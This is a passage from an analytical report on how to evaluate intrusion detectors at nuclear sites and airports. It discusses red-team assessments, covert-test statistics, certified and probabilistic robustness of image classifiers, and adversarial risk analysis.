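| Huang and colleagues | YOLOv5, visible light, physical, 10 videos | 100% | 8–36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, visible light, physical, 2 people | – | 4% undefended, at most about 35% defended |
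| Zhu and colleagues | Combined visible and thermal, physical | – | 29% on average |
| Hingun and colleagues | Three road-sign detectors, digital but realistic | 82–96% | 66–85% small sticker, 27–50% largest |
| Halak and colleagues | Tamper detector, generated readings | – | 92% classified correctly |

None of these experiments used a detector from a nuclear site, a radar or a fence sensor. In *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, a report for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, Sample and Eggers (2020) list physical adversarial examples among attacks on machine learning. They note that researchers have demonstrated every attack on the list in academic settings but that not all are viable in operation, and they rate none of them above standard cyber security risks. They give no measurements. A site that had tested its own detector against chosen inputs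 would have good reason to keep the result secret.

The physical trials show that a camera which detects nearly everyone in ordinary clothes will not necessarily detect nearly everyone who has prepared to evade it. They don't establish a detection rate for any particular fence, because the rate changed by tens of percentage points with the model, the angle and the preparation, and the alarm rule could change it by as much again. To estimate that rate, an evaluator would need to design inputs against the site's own detector and count complete crossings with the site's cameras, settings and alarm rule.

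## What do red-team results establish?

In July 2024 Sandia discussed its test results for Deliberate Motion Analytics with the NRC. By then testers had tried the system at double fences, beyond the fence line, along a shoreline and around a simulated small reactor. They ran 576 tests at the simulated reactor alone, according to Russell, with 408 crossings straight over the perimeter, 120 at corners and 48 on a diagonal. The results were good, but the NRC wanted a vulnerability assessment to find out whether the algorithm had unacceptable weaknesses that these tests had not revealed.

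A performance test uses tactics from a plan. In a vulnerability assessment, a red team of testers chooses tactics to defeat the system, looking for whatever the plan left out.

### The assessment of Deliberate Motion Analytics

Sandia describes the algorithm as artificial intelligence, a term that covers very different techniques. Russell lists clustering, which groups sensor responses that lie close together; multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several rival explanations of which responses come from the same moving object and drops the unlikely ones as more data arrive; and Bayesian techniques, which revise probabilities as new evidence arrives. Engineers can build all of these from explicit rules and probability models, without fitting a neural network to examples. The fusion algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily share the failures of person detectors, although the video software that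 supplies some of its data may.

Russell's plan of September 2025 covers only physical intrusion, because the software was still in development and not ready for a test against hackers. Testing starts with a short series of walks, runs and sphere drags to check that the equipment works. A Sandia team of security experts and the algorithm's developers then tries to get through undetected. The team is briefed on the sensors and the algorithm, devises attacks, carries them out and records the results. It can repeat these steps several times. If the developers change the software in response, they have to repeat the baseline tests in case the change has made detection or nuisance alarms worse.

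Outside specialists then repeat the same loop over about a month. Russell considered only the NRC's specialists essential. He also wanted to invite adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and Defense and staff from other national laboratories, but doubted they would all have money to travel. Anyone who couldn't come could suggest attacks by video call for the Sandia team to carry out. The plan doesn't specify how many attempts each tactic gets.

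When a red-team attempt succeeds, analysts have to work out whether a sensor or the algorithm was at fault. One sensor may detect an intruder that another misses, so a weakness in one sensor isn't necessarily a weakness in the whole system.

In April 2026 Russell expected the assessment to be complete in June, but no results appear to be public. The US research programme behind the assessment, the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, keeps a list of its reports, *Physical Security*. In late August the list included the plan but no findings. The programme had also scheduled a separate preliminary assessment of a version that guards water intakes, according to its 2025 slides.

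Secrecy could explain the lack of published results, whatever the testers found. Russell expected a restricted report, with a classified appendix for any weaknesses. In the field, testers record only a test number and whether the system detected the attempt. Russell expected this tally to be unclassified, but a description of what the testers did in each test, combined with the outcomes, might be secret. An outsider who learned only that 6 of 80 attempts had got through couldn't tell whether six tactics had each worked once or one tactic had worked all six times it was tried. Secrecy also complicates repairs, because the small company that wrote the code has no security clearances, so Sandia may be unable to tell it what to fix.

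### Johnston's case against performance testing

Roger Johnston, a physicist who led vulnerability assessment teams at Los Alamos and then at Argonne National Laboratory, has long argued that performance testing cannot replace vulnerability assessment. His Los Alamos team had assessed hundreds of security devices and systems by the time he published *Effective Vulnerability Assessments* (Johnston, 2004). He accepts that tests of durability, ergonomics or behaviour in bad weather are very useful, but says that people often confuse them with vulnerability assessments. In *Debunking vulnerability assessment myths*, published by SecurityInfoWatch, he and Jon Warner add that the purpose of an assessment is not to measure performance or produce metrics, and that a product cannot pass one.

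Johnston thinks assessors who don't want to find problems are unlikely to find any, so he would exclude a system's developers and sellers from assessing it. By that standard, Sandia's internal team is a poor judge of the algorithm, however much the developers know about it, and Russell has good reason to treat the NRC's specialists as essential. Johnston also objects that risk analysis often treats an attacker's chances as random and multiplies them together, as path analysis does with the chances of a miss at successive sensors. He calls this a poor assumption when the adversary is deliberate and intelligent.

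Johnston's evidence in *Philosophy on Vulnerability Assessments* is mostly experience. He reports that his Argonne team repeatedly found surprising, easily exploited weaknesses that manufacturers, managers and more conventional assessors had all overlooked. He gives no counts and no comparison of the two kinds of assessor on the same devices under the same conditions. Still, little evidence is needed to show that a checklist will miss weaknesses that aren't on it.

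His most controversial rule is that an assessment which finds nothing is useless, and that the client should repeat it with different assessors. Taken literally, this means that no amount of fruitless searching could ever count in a system's favour. A small calculation shows where he has a point. Suppose that, before the assessment, we think it 95% likely that a system has a serious weakness. A good team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, and a poor team 10% of the time. If the good team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to

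(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05) ≈ 0.79

and if the poor team finds nothing, it falls only to about 0.94. So a null result does carry information, and more of it when the team is good, but it leaves a serious weakness likely if we thought one very likely to begin with. Johnston does think so, since he holds that undiscovered vulnerabilities always exist.

The NRC's guidance on performance tests partly answers his objection. As Horowitz summarises it, testers should choose the most vulnerable part of each segment, the approach most likely to defeat it, and weather that makes defeat easier. They need at least 30 tests, all with successful detections, to show a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Such a result applies to the hardest tactic to detect that the testers know of, which makes it much more useful than an average over easy ones. But if nobody has found the hardest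 tactic of all, the testers will run their 30 trials on an easier one.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport checkpoints have a longer public record than nuclear sites of tests in which the testers choose their tactics. Undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general try to carry simulated weapons or explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. In June 2015 the press reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, which matches the 96% failure rate for screeners given in Techdirt's *TSA*.

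No official source has confirmed the figure. Roth (2015), then inspector general, told Congress in November that the latest test results were classified, but that the audit had met the government's auditing standards. The Washington Times (2015) reported that he called the results "disappointing and troubling". The tests covered eight airports, and he blamed technology, procedures and human error. It is unclear whether the leaked figure comes from these tests or an earlier round.

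If the 70 attempts were independent, three detections would put the detection rate for attempts like these between about 1% and 12%, with 95% confidence. The small number of tests is therefore not a serious problem. The main uncertainty is which other attempts this rate applies to, because the public doesn't know what methods the investigators used or how they chose them.

Other evidence suggests that the result was no fluke. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal covert tests had given similar results. Screeners also took routine tests every month, but Roering (2015), a TSA employee, told the Senate that no performance metric depended on them and that a screener might never face a covert test. She blamed complacency on the lack of regular, realistic testing.

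According to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the 2015 tests also covered Automated Target Recognition, software that marks suspicious areas on body-scanner images. An attempt succeeds if the software marks nothing (a sensing failure) or if it marks the right place and the screener misjudges it (an assessment failure). These failures need different fixes, but an overall success rate doesn't separate them.

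Later rounds are just as hard to compare. The official summary by DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office, mentions weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures but gives no rate. Blaze Media's *TSA screeners failed to detect most test weapons in undercover operation* (2017), which relies on ABC News, says that screeners missed more than half of the test weapons. This doesn't establish an improvement from the earlier 96%, because the investigators may have used easier or harder tactics in 2017. GAO (2019), the congressional audit office, notes that the TSA also found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015.

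Covert tests continue. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again lists weaknesses without giving rates. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit of checkpoints. Former Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem had testified that all the audit's recommendations were already in place, but a memo from the inspector general undercut her account. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the audit's findings still apply.

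### From one success to a rate

A successful attempt proves that the system can miss someone, which may be news to its owners. It doesn't yet prove that the tactic is a good one. Suppose a red team tries a hundred different tactics once each against a sensor that detects every one of them 97% of the time. The chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so the team will almost certainly come away with a "successful" tactic that is no better than the others. To find out, it has to repeat the tactic and leave the original miss out of the count, because that miss is the reason for choosing it. If the repeat trials give 14 misses in 20, the weakness is real, and the team has a rate for this tactic.

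Johnston divides an assessment into thirteen steps. The ninth is demonstrating the attacks, and the eleventh is testing them rigorously. He says many assessments end at the eighth, when the assessors have only judged whether each attack is feasible.

Even a well-measured success rate depends on the team that produced it. If testers get through in 14 of 20 attempts, that figure reflects their practice, their equipment and their knowledge of the sensor. More practice might raise it to 19 of 20. A rate pooled over everything a team tried is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how the team spent its time. Against the same sensor, a team that mostly explores odd ideas will have a low rate, while one that finds a weakness on the first morning and uses it all week will have a high one.

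We can conclude more from a red-team result if we know how the testers compare with the adversary. An adversary with at least the same skills, knowledge and equipment could do what the testers did. A success by unskilled testers therefore counts more heavily against a system than a success by experts, because more people could copy it. Techdirt quotes Roth as testifying that his testers had no "special knowledge or training", which makes their success more damaging. Failures are more informative when the testers are experts. If experts with full information can't get through, amateurs probably can't either, but experts may succeed where amateurs failed.

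### Four hundred hours without a success

Suppose a red team searches for 400 hours and finds no tactic that gets through. Let r be the rate at which such a team makes discoveries, per hour of search, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of finding nothing in 400 hours is then e⁻⁴⁰⁰ʳ, which falls to 5% when

r = ln 20 / 400 ≈ 3/400 = 0.0075 per hour

or one discovery in about 133 hours. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this. It is the rule for random trials again, with hours in place of trials.

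The bound is weaker than it looks. Suppose the adversary is exactly as good as the red team and makes discoveries at the highest rate that the bound allows:

| Adversary's search | Chance of finding a way through |
|---|---|
| 14 hours | 10% |
| 40 hours | 26% |
| 100 hours | 53% |
| 400 hours | 95% |

An adversary who searches for as long as the red team did could therefore have a 95% chance of success, and the red team's failure would not contradict that figure at this confidence level. To show that the chance is at most 10%, the red team would have to search without success for about 11,400 hours, which is 28 times as long as the adversary searches and nearly six years of full-time work for one person.

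These figures concern the chance of finding a weak tactic, not the probability of detection. If a red team finds no weak tactic, its results don't show how often the sensor would detect an adversary who used one.

The assumption of a constant rate can fail in either direction. If the team tries its best ideas first, its rate will fall over time, and the bound will overstate what further searching would achieve. But a team that needs 500 hours to understand the equipment or build its tools will find nothing in the first 400 hours, however weak the sensor is. Johnston's experience points to an effect of this kind. He says that an assessment spread over a long period usually gives better results than a short one at full effort with the same number of labour hours. The rate can also jump when someone publishes a new method.

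The adversary may not resemble the team either. A real group may have an insider, more money or a skill that the team lacks, or it may have far fewer resources. Several groups may search at once, and only one needs to succeed. Groups also choose whether to attack. If one group in ten finds a weakness and the other nine give up, only 10% of searches succeed, but every attack on the site comes from a group that already knows a weakness.

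A second team can provide a rough check on how much the first one missed. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Johnston and Warner find new weaknesses every time they re-examine a device, including some that other assessors missed, and other assessors find some that Johnston and Warner missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team has found a third of what the first team found. If it has also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30, of which the two teams together have found 18. This method, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

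### Weak attacks and strong claims

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading a failed search can be. Developers of defences against adversarial examples usually attack their own defences before publishing, and report how often the defended model still gets the right answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine such defences from a single leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that disrupted the gradient, which attackers usually use to find adversarial examples. Searches that used the disrupted gradient failed, so these defences looked strong even though adversarial examples still existed close to the original images. After adapting their search to this effect, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly, without changing the images more than the developers had allowed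 for.

The original tests had measured the failure of one search method. Against the same models, the developers' discovery rate was close to zero and the re-testers' was high. The second condition failed here because the later attackers did not resemble the earlier ones.

Developers can sincerely try to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence, and still carry out weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and got past all thirteen. They chose the defences to illustrate a variety of approaches, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in defences for language models.

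One of the nine defences in the 2018 study performed about as well as its developers had said. It retrained the model on adversarial examples from a strong search. A failed attack by skilled outsiders who wanted to succeed is better evidence than a failed attack by the developers, so Johnston's rule about null results seems too harsh here. But it is evidence only about the attacks that people have tried. Only a proof can cover every input within a stated set, and such proofs also have limits.

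When a red team finds no weaknesses in a system, the result is more credible if the team has shown that its methods work. Somebody can test this by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system without telling the team. If the team finds eight out of ten, its failure to find any in the real system is stronger evidence of security than if it finds only one. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so eight out of ten probably overestimates the team's skill.

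### Do red teams know too much?

An operator whose sensor fails an assessment can fairly object that the test was unrealistic. Under Sandia's plan, the testers learn how the algorithm works from its developers. They can try again after each failure without risking arrest, and they have unlimited time to discuss what went wrong. Few intruders would have any of these advantages. Knowledge of the detector can make a large difference. In the thermal camera experiments, the crafted clothing worked much less well against detectors it was not designed for.

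This reply is right that a fully briefed team's success rate does not predict how intruders in general will do, and a site that treated it as a prediction could spend its money badly. The reply is much less convincing as a reason to ignore the weakness. Johnston tells assessors to assume that the adversary knows and understands the security system, a principle he calls Shannon's Maxim. Insiders already know the system, and anyone can buy a commercial sensor and study it. A briefing also partly makes up for the testers' limited time, because it saves them weeks of work that a patient adversary would do without a deadline.

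Red teams also work under restrictions that intruders don't share. Johnston mentions limited budgets, the need to keep a site safe and secure during tests, and the difficulty of realism inside high-security facilities. Sometimes the defenders also get an advantage, such as time to prepare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* describes an older NRC programme of mock attacks on nuclear plants, whose owners strengthened security in advance. By 1998 the programme had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them (47%) the defenders failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists is a persistent critic of the NRC. The exercises tested guards as well as sensors, so the 47% is not a miss rate for detection, but it does suggest that advance notice doesn't reliably hide weaknesses.

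Winning such an exercise wasn't strong evidence of a plant's security either. If a plant stops the only mock attack it faces, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would stop more than 5% of attacks like that one.

Testers can measure the effect of knowledge by adding it in stages. They could start with only public information, then study a purchased copy of the sensor, and finally get the full briefing. If they make no progress until the briefing and then get through within a day, the site is relying on the secrecy of its design, which a single employee could reveal. If they get through in the first stage, the complaint that the testers knew more than a real attacker would no longer applies. Either result is more useful than a single success rate, particularly if the testers also record how much effort each stage took.

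## Can the worst case be proved, or replaced by something milder?

A certificate is a proof that a model's output is the same for every input in a stated set. The set is usually every image within some distance, called the certified radius, of a given image. The proof covers inputs that no red team has tried, so its value doesn't depend on how good the testers were.

### What a certificate covers

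*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a camera's model fails to detect a person in the dark, a certificate for that image guarantees only that the model will still fail to detect the person after any small change to the image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the chosen radius.

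Exact verification is one of several ways to obtain certificates. A solver treats the network as a system of constraints and either finds an input that changes the answer or proves that none exists. Researchers used this method to settle which of the 500 properties in the vehicle collision network could fail. The solver's running time can grow exponentially, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, so the method suits small networks best.

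Developers can also build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, called its Lipschitz constant. If the score for "person" exceeds the score for "no person" by m, reversing their order requires a change to the image of length at least m/(√2 × L). With m = 2 and L = 1, that minimum is 1.41. Calculating it for an image takes a single run of the network, but developers have to design the network for it from the start.

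### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any model, including large ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that it can guarantee without further knowledge of the model. For a detector with two possible answers, "person" and "no person", the procedure is as follows:

1. Add to every value in the image an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s.
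2. Run the model on the noisy copy and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise, and take the majority answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that answer.
5. If p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than the following radius can alter the majority:

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If s = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A majority of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and one of 99.9% gives 1.55.

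To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look among all models with the same p for the one that would lose its majority after the smallest change to the image. That model has a flat boundary, which was also the extreme case in the geometry of noise. With p = 0.99, the boundary is 1.16 from the image. If an adversary moves the image straight towards it, the probability of the majority answer falls to 0.91 after a move of 0.5, to 0.63 after 1.0, and to one half at 1.16. Any other model with the same p keeps its majority at least that far.

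This is consistent with the finding by Ford and colleagues that noisy copies tend to have errors close by. The underlying model still makes those errors, but the smoothed detector takes a vote over many copies, so no single copy decides the answer.

### When the defender supplies the randomness

Random trials of an ordinary detector can't bound its worst case, because an adversary may choose an input that the testers would almost never draw. Smoothing also relies on random trials, but it can bound the worst case within the radius because the defender adds noise after the adversary has chosen the image, and the adversary can neither predict nor influence that noise. A small alteration to the image only shifts the centre of the noise, and the shifted noise overlaps so much with the original that the vote can't change much. The argument would fail if the defender reused a fixed list of noise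 values and an adversary obtained it.

The guarantee also applies starting from the altered image, which may be the only one a camera at a fence captures. Suppose the smoothed detector outputs "no person" with a radius of 1.16. It would then give the same output for every image within 1.16 of this one. If the adversary's alteration was that small, those images include the unaltered original, so the alteration did not cause the miss.

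Like a performance test, this procedure produces a bound with a confidence level. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely majority answer and a separate 100,000 to calculate p, with at most a 0.1% chance of stating a radius that was too large. The arithmetic is the same as for walk tests. If 59 copies out of 59 give the same answer, p is at least 95% at 95% confidence, and with s = 0.5 the radius is 0.82. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, at 99.9% confidence p is only known to be at least

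0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

so the radius can't exceed about 3.8s, or 1.9 here.

These calculations are slow. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one full-size image, while a vote with 100 copies and no certificate took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster version and tests it on two small computers, including a Raspberry Pi 4, but with much smaller images.

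If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, and an adversary can try to cause this with a change smaller than the certified radius. A site could treat every abstention as an alarm, but Cohen and colleagues report that their procedure abstained on 1% of ordinary images even with 10,000 copies of each. At one image a second, that would be 864 alarms a day, while the NRC recommends no more than one nuisance alarm per zone. Their model had to choose among a thousand categories, so a person detector might abstain less often. A site could also require a wider margin. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the majority answer keeps a probability of at least 75% for all changes up to 0.83.

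Noise makes images harder to recognise as well. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

| Certified radius | Noise, s | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Three accuracies on one benchmark

For a given model and set of permitted changes, researchers can measure an upper and a lower bound on the share of images the model would get right whatever the adversary did. The upper bound is the accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried, and the lower bound is the certified accuracy.

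The standard benchmark for comparing them is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and in the usual test the adversary may change every value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of searches, some of which use the model's internals and some only its outputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models with ordinary ones. The certified figures below are for HyCAS, a smoothing method from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

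| Model | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 levels per value | 94.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Defended models in *VanillaBench* | 8 levels per value | 82–94% | 27–64% | – |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | Total length 0.5 | 94.7% | 80.5% | – |
| HyCAS | Total length 0.75 | 85.4% | – | 44.3% |

HyCAS uses a different measure of distance from the 8-level test, but a conversion is possible. A change of 8 levels in every value has a total length of

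(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

so a certificate with a radius of 2.0 covers all such changes. At that radius, HyCAS certifies 12.5% of images. Under attack, the best of the defended models in *VanillaBench* gets 64% right. The distance between 12.5% and 64% exaggerates our ignorance, because the two figures belong to different models and HyCAS was not built for this kind of change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) names Lipschitz-based methods as the leaders in certified accuracy at 8 levels. But some of the gap is real. Melis and colleagues explain that models trained against attacks do well under attack but are generally hard to certify, while training purely for certification lowers ordinary accuracy.

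Better proofs can raise the certified accuracy, and better attacks can lower the accuracy measured under attack, without any change in the model. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an undefended network, three steps of gradient search left 3.1% of correct answers unchanged, ten steps left 0.05%, and AutoAttack left none. RobustBench uses a fixed attack because adaptive attacks take too long and can't be standardised. It tries to limit the resulting error by restricting which kinds of model it accepts.

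Certified accuracy is also partly an average, because it takes the worst case over small changes to each image but averages over the test set. HyCAS has no certificate at radius 0.75 for more than half of the test images. An intruder who can choose the scene, by waiting for fog or crouching behind something, may be able to choose one that has no certificate.

### Pixels and people

An intruder at a fence doesn't make small changes to pixels. Suppose a person fills 2% of an image 224 pixels square, which is about 1,000 pixels or 3,000 values, and puts on a jacket that changes each value by a fifth of the brightness range. The length of the change is

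0.2 × √3,000 ≈ 11

or more than nine times the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example. If the person changed only those 3,000 values, and all by the same amount, the certificate would cover changes of about five levels out of 255. Crouching or taking another route changes even more of the image. The certificate remains valid, but it is about different images.

Changes with a simple mathematical description are easier to cover. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the model, so a defender could apply it to overall brightness instead of separate pixels. The defender would add one random amount to every pixel, run the detector, and repeat with a new random amount each time. If the random amounts have a standard deviation of a fifth of the brightness range and p = 0.99, the majority answer can't change for any uniform shift of up to 47% of the range, provided no part of the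 image reaches pure black or white. That is far more than the pixel certificate covers, because the defender has given up protection against every other kind of change.

Posture and cover have no such description. Software can't turn a picture of someone walking into the exact picture of the same person crawling by adding a number to it. A developer could certify a detector against every posture in a computer model of the human body, but the proof would apply to real people only as far as the model matched them. An evaluator who receives a certificate should ask which physical actions its set contains. If the set contains only pixel changes too small to see, the certificate provides almost no information about the detection probability for a person who crawls.

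### A worst case by calculation

Worst-case analysis is sometimes possible without covering every pixel of an image. In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) studied systems that combine readings from many sensors to track an object. They assume a very strong adversary who tampers with data rather than sneaking past a sensor. This adversary can replace the readings of any number of sensors with any values, and can switch to different sensors at every moment.

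Their protection predicts what a genuine sensor should read and rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. Designers can therefore calculate the most damage that accepted false readings can do. Suppose a system averages 50 position sensors, an adversary controls 10 of them, and the tolerance is 3 metres. Even if the adversary knows the rule, those 10 sensors can pull the average at most 10 × 3 / 50 = 0.6 metres from the predicted position.

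Fang and colleagues use the same reasoning for a second check, which tests whether too many readings cluster at similar distances from the prediction. They work out the most damaging set of readings that would pass both checks and calculate the resulting error directly. They argue that trying many attacks instead would take far more computing and would never reach the true worst case. They report that the second check can greatly reduce the worst-case error when an informed adversary controls many sensors, though it slightly reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

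They also simulated a vehicle with 50 position sensors, in which an adversary who had no knowledge of the protection controlled 40 of the sensors. The tracking error was the same, to the three digits reported, as that of an ideal system given the identities of the 10 trustworthy sensors.

The calculation works because the designers wrote the acceptance rule, using a few numbers whose effects they can trace. A site could do something similar for a fusion algorithm with explicit rules, but it would be much harder for a neural network that reads camera images. The 0.6-metre figure also covers only one moment. Predictions depend on readings the system accepted earlier, so false readings that distort one prediction may also distort the next. An evaluator would still have to convert the error in metres into a chance that the alarm sounds.

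### Robustness to most changes

Some researchers think that worst-case measures ask for too much. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose that a model should give the right answer for most small changes to an image instead of all of them. The definition requires a set of permitted changes, a probability distribution over that set, and a tolerance ρ. A model is probabilistically robust on an image if

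P(correct answer after a random change) ≥ 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.01, at most 1% of random changes may lead to an error. Robey and colleagues also propose a way to train models for this goal. They draw random changes to each training image and adjust the model to reduce its average loss on the worst few per cent of those changes. The rare-event estimators for random trials, by contrast, measure how often a finished model fails.

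They argue that training against the worst change lowers ordinary accuracy, often by about ten percentage points on CIFAR-10, for the sake of a few rare changes that occupy a tiny part of the permitted set. They add that it needs far more training examples for some problems, and that engineers in other fields, such as control theory, already accept designs that work with high probability.

The reported gains are substantial. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels. DALE did best under attack among the compared methods that train against attacks.

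| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct for at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against attacks (DALE) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method loses almost no ordinary accuracy and beats every other method on random changes. Robey and colleagues give its lead as more than six percentage points, but in their table it is 5.7. If the changes come from sensor noise or a vibrating mast, this is the best of the three models.

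If an adversary selects the change, the model gets 0.7% of images right, slightly worse than with ordinary training. The two results are compatible because an adversary needs only one harmful change, even if it is one in a hundred or one in a million, provided they can find it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method gave some protection, with 26% correct under attack. But the best attack-trained model there reached about 95% under attack and was nearly as good on random changes.

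### Why the milder standard is cheap

Robey and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with two categories, that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to most changes shrinks towards zero as the number of values in the input grows, while the loss from requiring robustness to all changes does not. They present this as an advantage of the milder standard, but the geometry behind the result also shows that the standard gives little protection.

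In their simplified problem, the permitted changes fill a ball of radius r, and the boundary between the categories is flat. As with the noisy images, a random change hardly moves the input towards the boundary. With 3,072 values, 99% of random changes move it by less than about

2.33 × r / √3,072 ≈ 0.04r

A model can therefore meet the 99% standard with a boundary only 4% of the permitted distance away, and an adversary who knows the direction can reach it with a change that small. For an image with 150,528 values, the boundary can be as close as 0.6% of the permitted distance. The milder standard reduces accuracy so little because, in this setting, it amounts to a worst-case standard for much smaller changes.

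Probabilistic robustness may still help against an adversary with little control over which change occurs, as a low miss rate in random trials does. The stricter standard also lowers ordinary accuracy, which matters at a site where most intruders make no special preparations. If the accuracies in the table were detection rates, the model trained for probabilistic robustness would detect more intruders overall as long as fewer than about 15% of them used a chosen change. But a site usually doesn't know that share, and the intruders it most needs to stop may be the ones who prepare.

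### Searching for the worst distribution

Probabilistic robustness also requires someone to pick the distribution of changes, and Wang and colleagues note that assessors rarely know the right one. Their non-parametric version uses a set of distributions instead and reports the lowest probability of a correct answer over that set. They prove that this lowest probability lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under any one distribution in the set. If the set includes every possible distribution, the lowest probability equals worst-case robustness, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on the most harmful change.

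For one CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 16 levels per value, 97% of correct answers survived uniform random noise. When Wang and colleagues trained a second model to find a more harmful distribution, 76% survived. None survived AutoAttack. Testing with the learned distribution instead of uniform noise would give an assessor a more cautious figure, but one still 76 percentage points too high for an adversary who can choose the change.

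Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, but like the result of an attack, it may be too high, because the search doesn't always find the lowest value even within its own set. A distribution that can adapt to each image should do at least as much harm as a fixed one, since a fixed distribution is a special case. But in their tests on this network, 84% of answers survived the adaptable distribution and only 73% survived the fixed one.

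They say that the measure is for random changes or unsophisticated attackers and does not replace worst-case robustness. If the worst case is too pessimistic for a site with capable adversaries, it is better to exclude changes that no intruder could make and still assume that the intruder picks the best of the rest. The road-sign experiments did this by testing stickers designed to defeat the detector under realistic viewing angles and lighting.

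## Can a probability take account of the adversary's choice?

An evaluator who assumes that the intruder always picks the best available tactic doesn't have to judge what intruders are like, but may get a figure that is far too pessimistic for most of them. To allow for the intruder's choice and still report a probability, an analyst can estimate how likely each tactic is and average the detection probabilities using those estimates as weights, or a defender can vary the sensor's settings at random and calculate a detection probability that holds whatever the intruder does. Several risk analysts reject the first approach, and one of them also has doubts about the second.

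Much of the argument is about how often attacks happen, which is a separate matter from detection. If a site faces at most one attempt a year, the chance that somebody gets past a sensor undetected in that year is

P(attempt) × Σ q(t) × (1 − D(s, t))

Here q(t) is the probability that an intruder who makes an attempt uses tactic t, and D(s, t) is again the chance that a sensor with setting s detects that tactic under fixed conditions. Testers can measure D, but they can't measure P(attempt) at a site that has had few attacks or none. The detection probability depends on q(t), though it doesn't contain P(attempt).

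### Beliefs about the adversary

In adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) set out in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, q(t) expresses the analyst's own beliefs. Such a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given what they know, so it doesn't require a record of past attacks.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the analyst's uncertainty into three kinds. In the case of a fence alarm, the first is whether the alarm will sound for a given setting and tactic. The second is what the intruder wants, knows and can do. The third is how the intruder decides, which might be by careful calculation, by habit or at random.

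To find q(t), the analyst works through the problem from the intruder's side:

1. Write down probability distributions for the intruder's aims, resources and beliefs about the sensor.
2. Draw one imaginary intruder from these distributions.
3. Work out which tactic that intruder would choose.
4. Repeat many times, and use the share of intruders who choose each tactic as q(t).
5. Pick the setting that does best on average against this mix.

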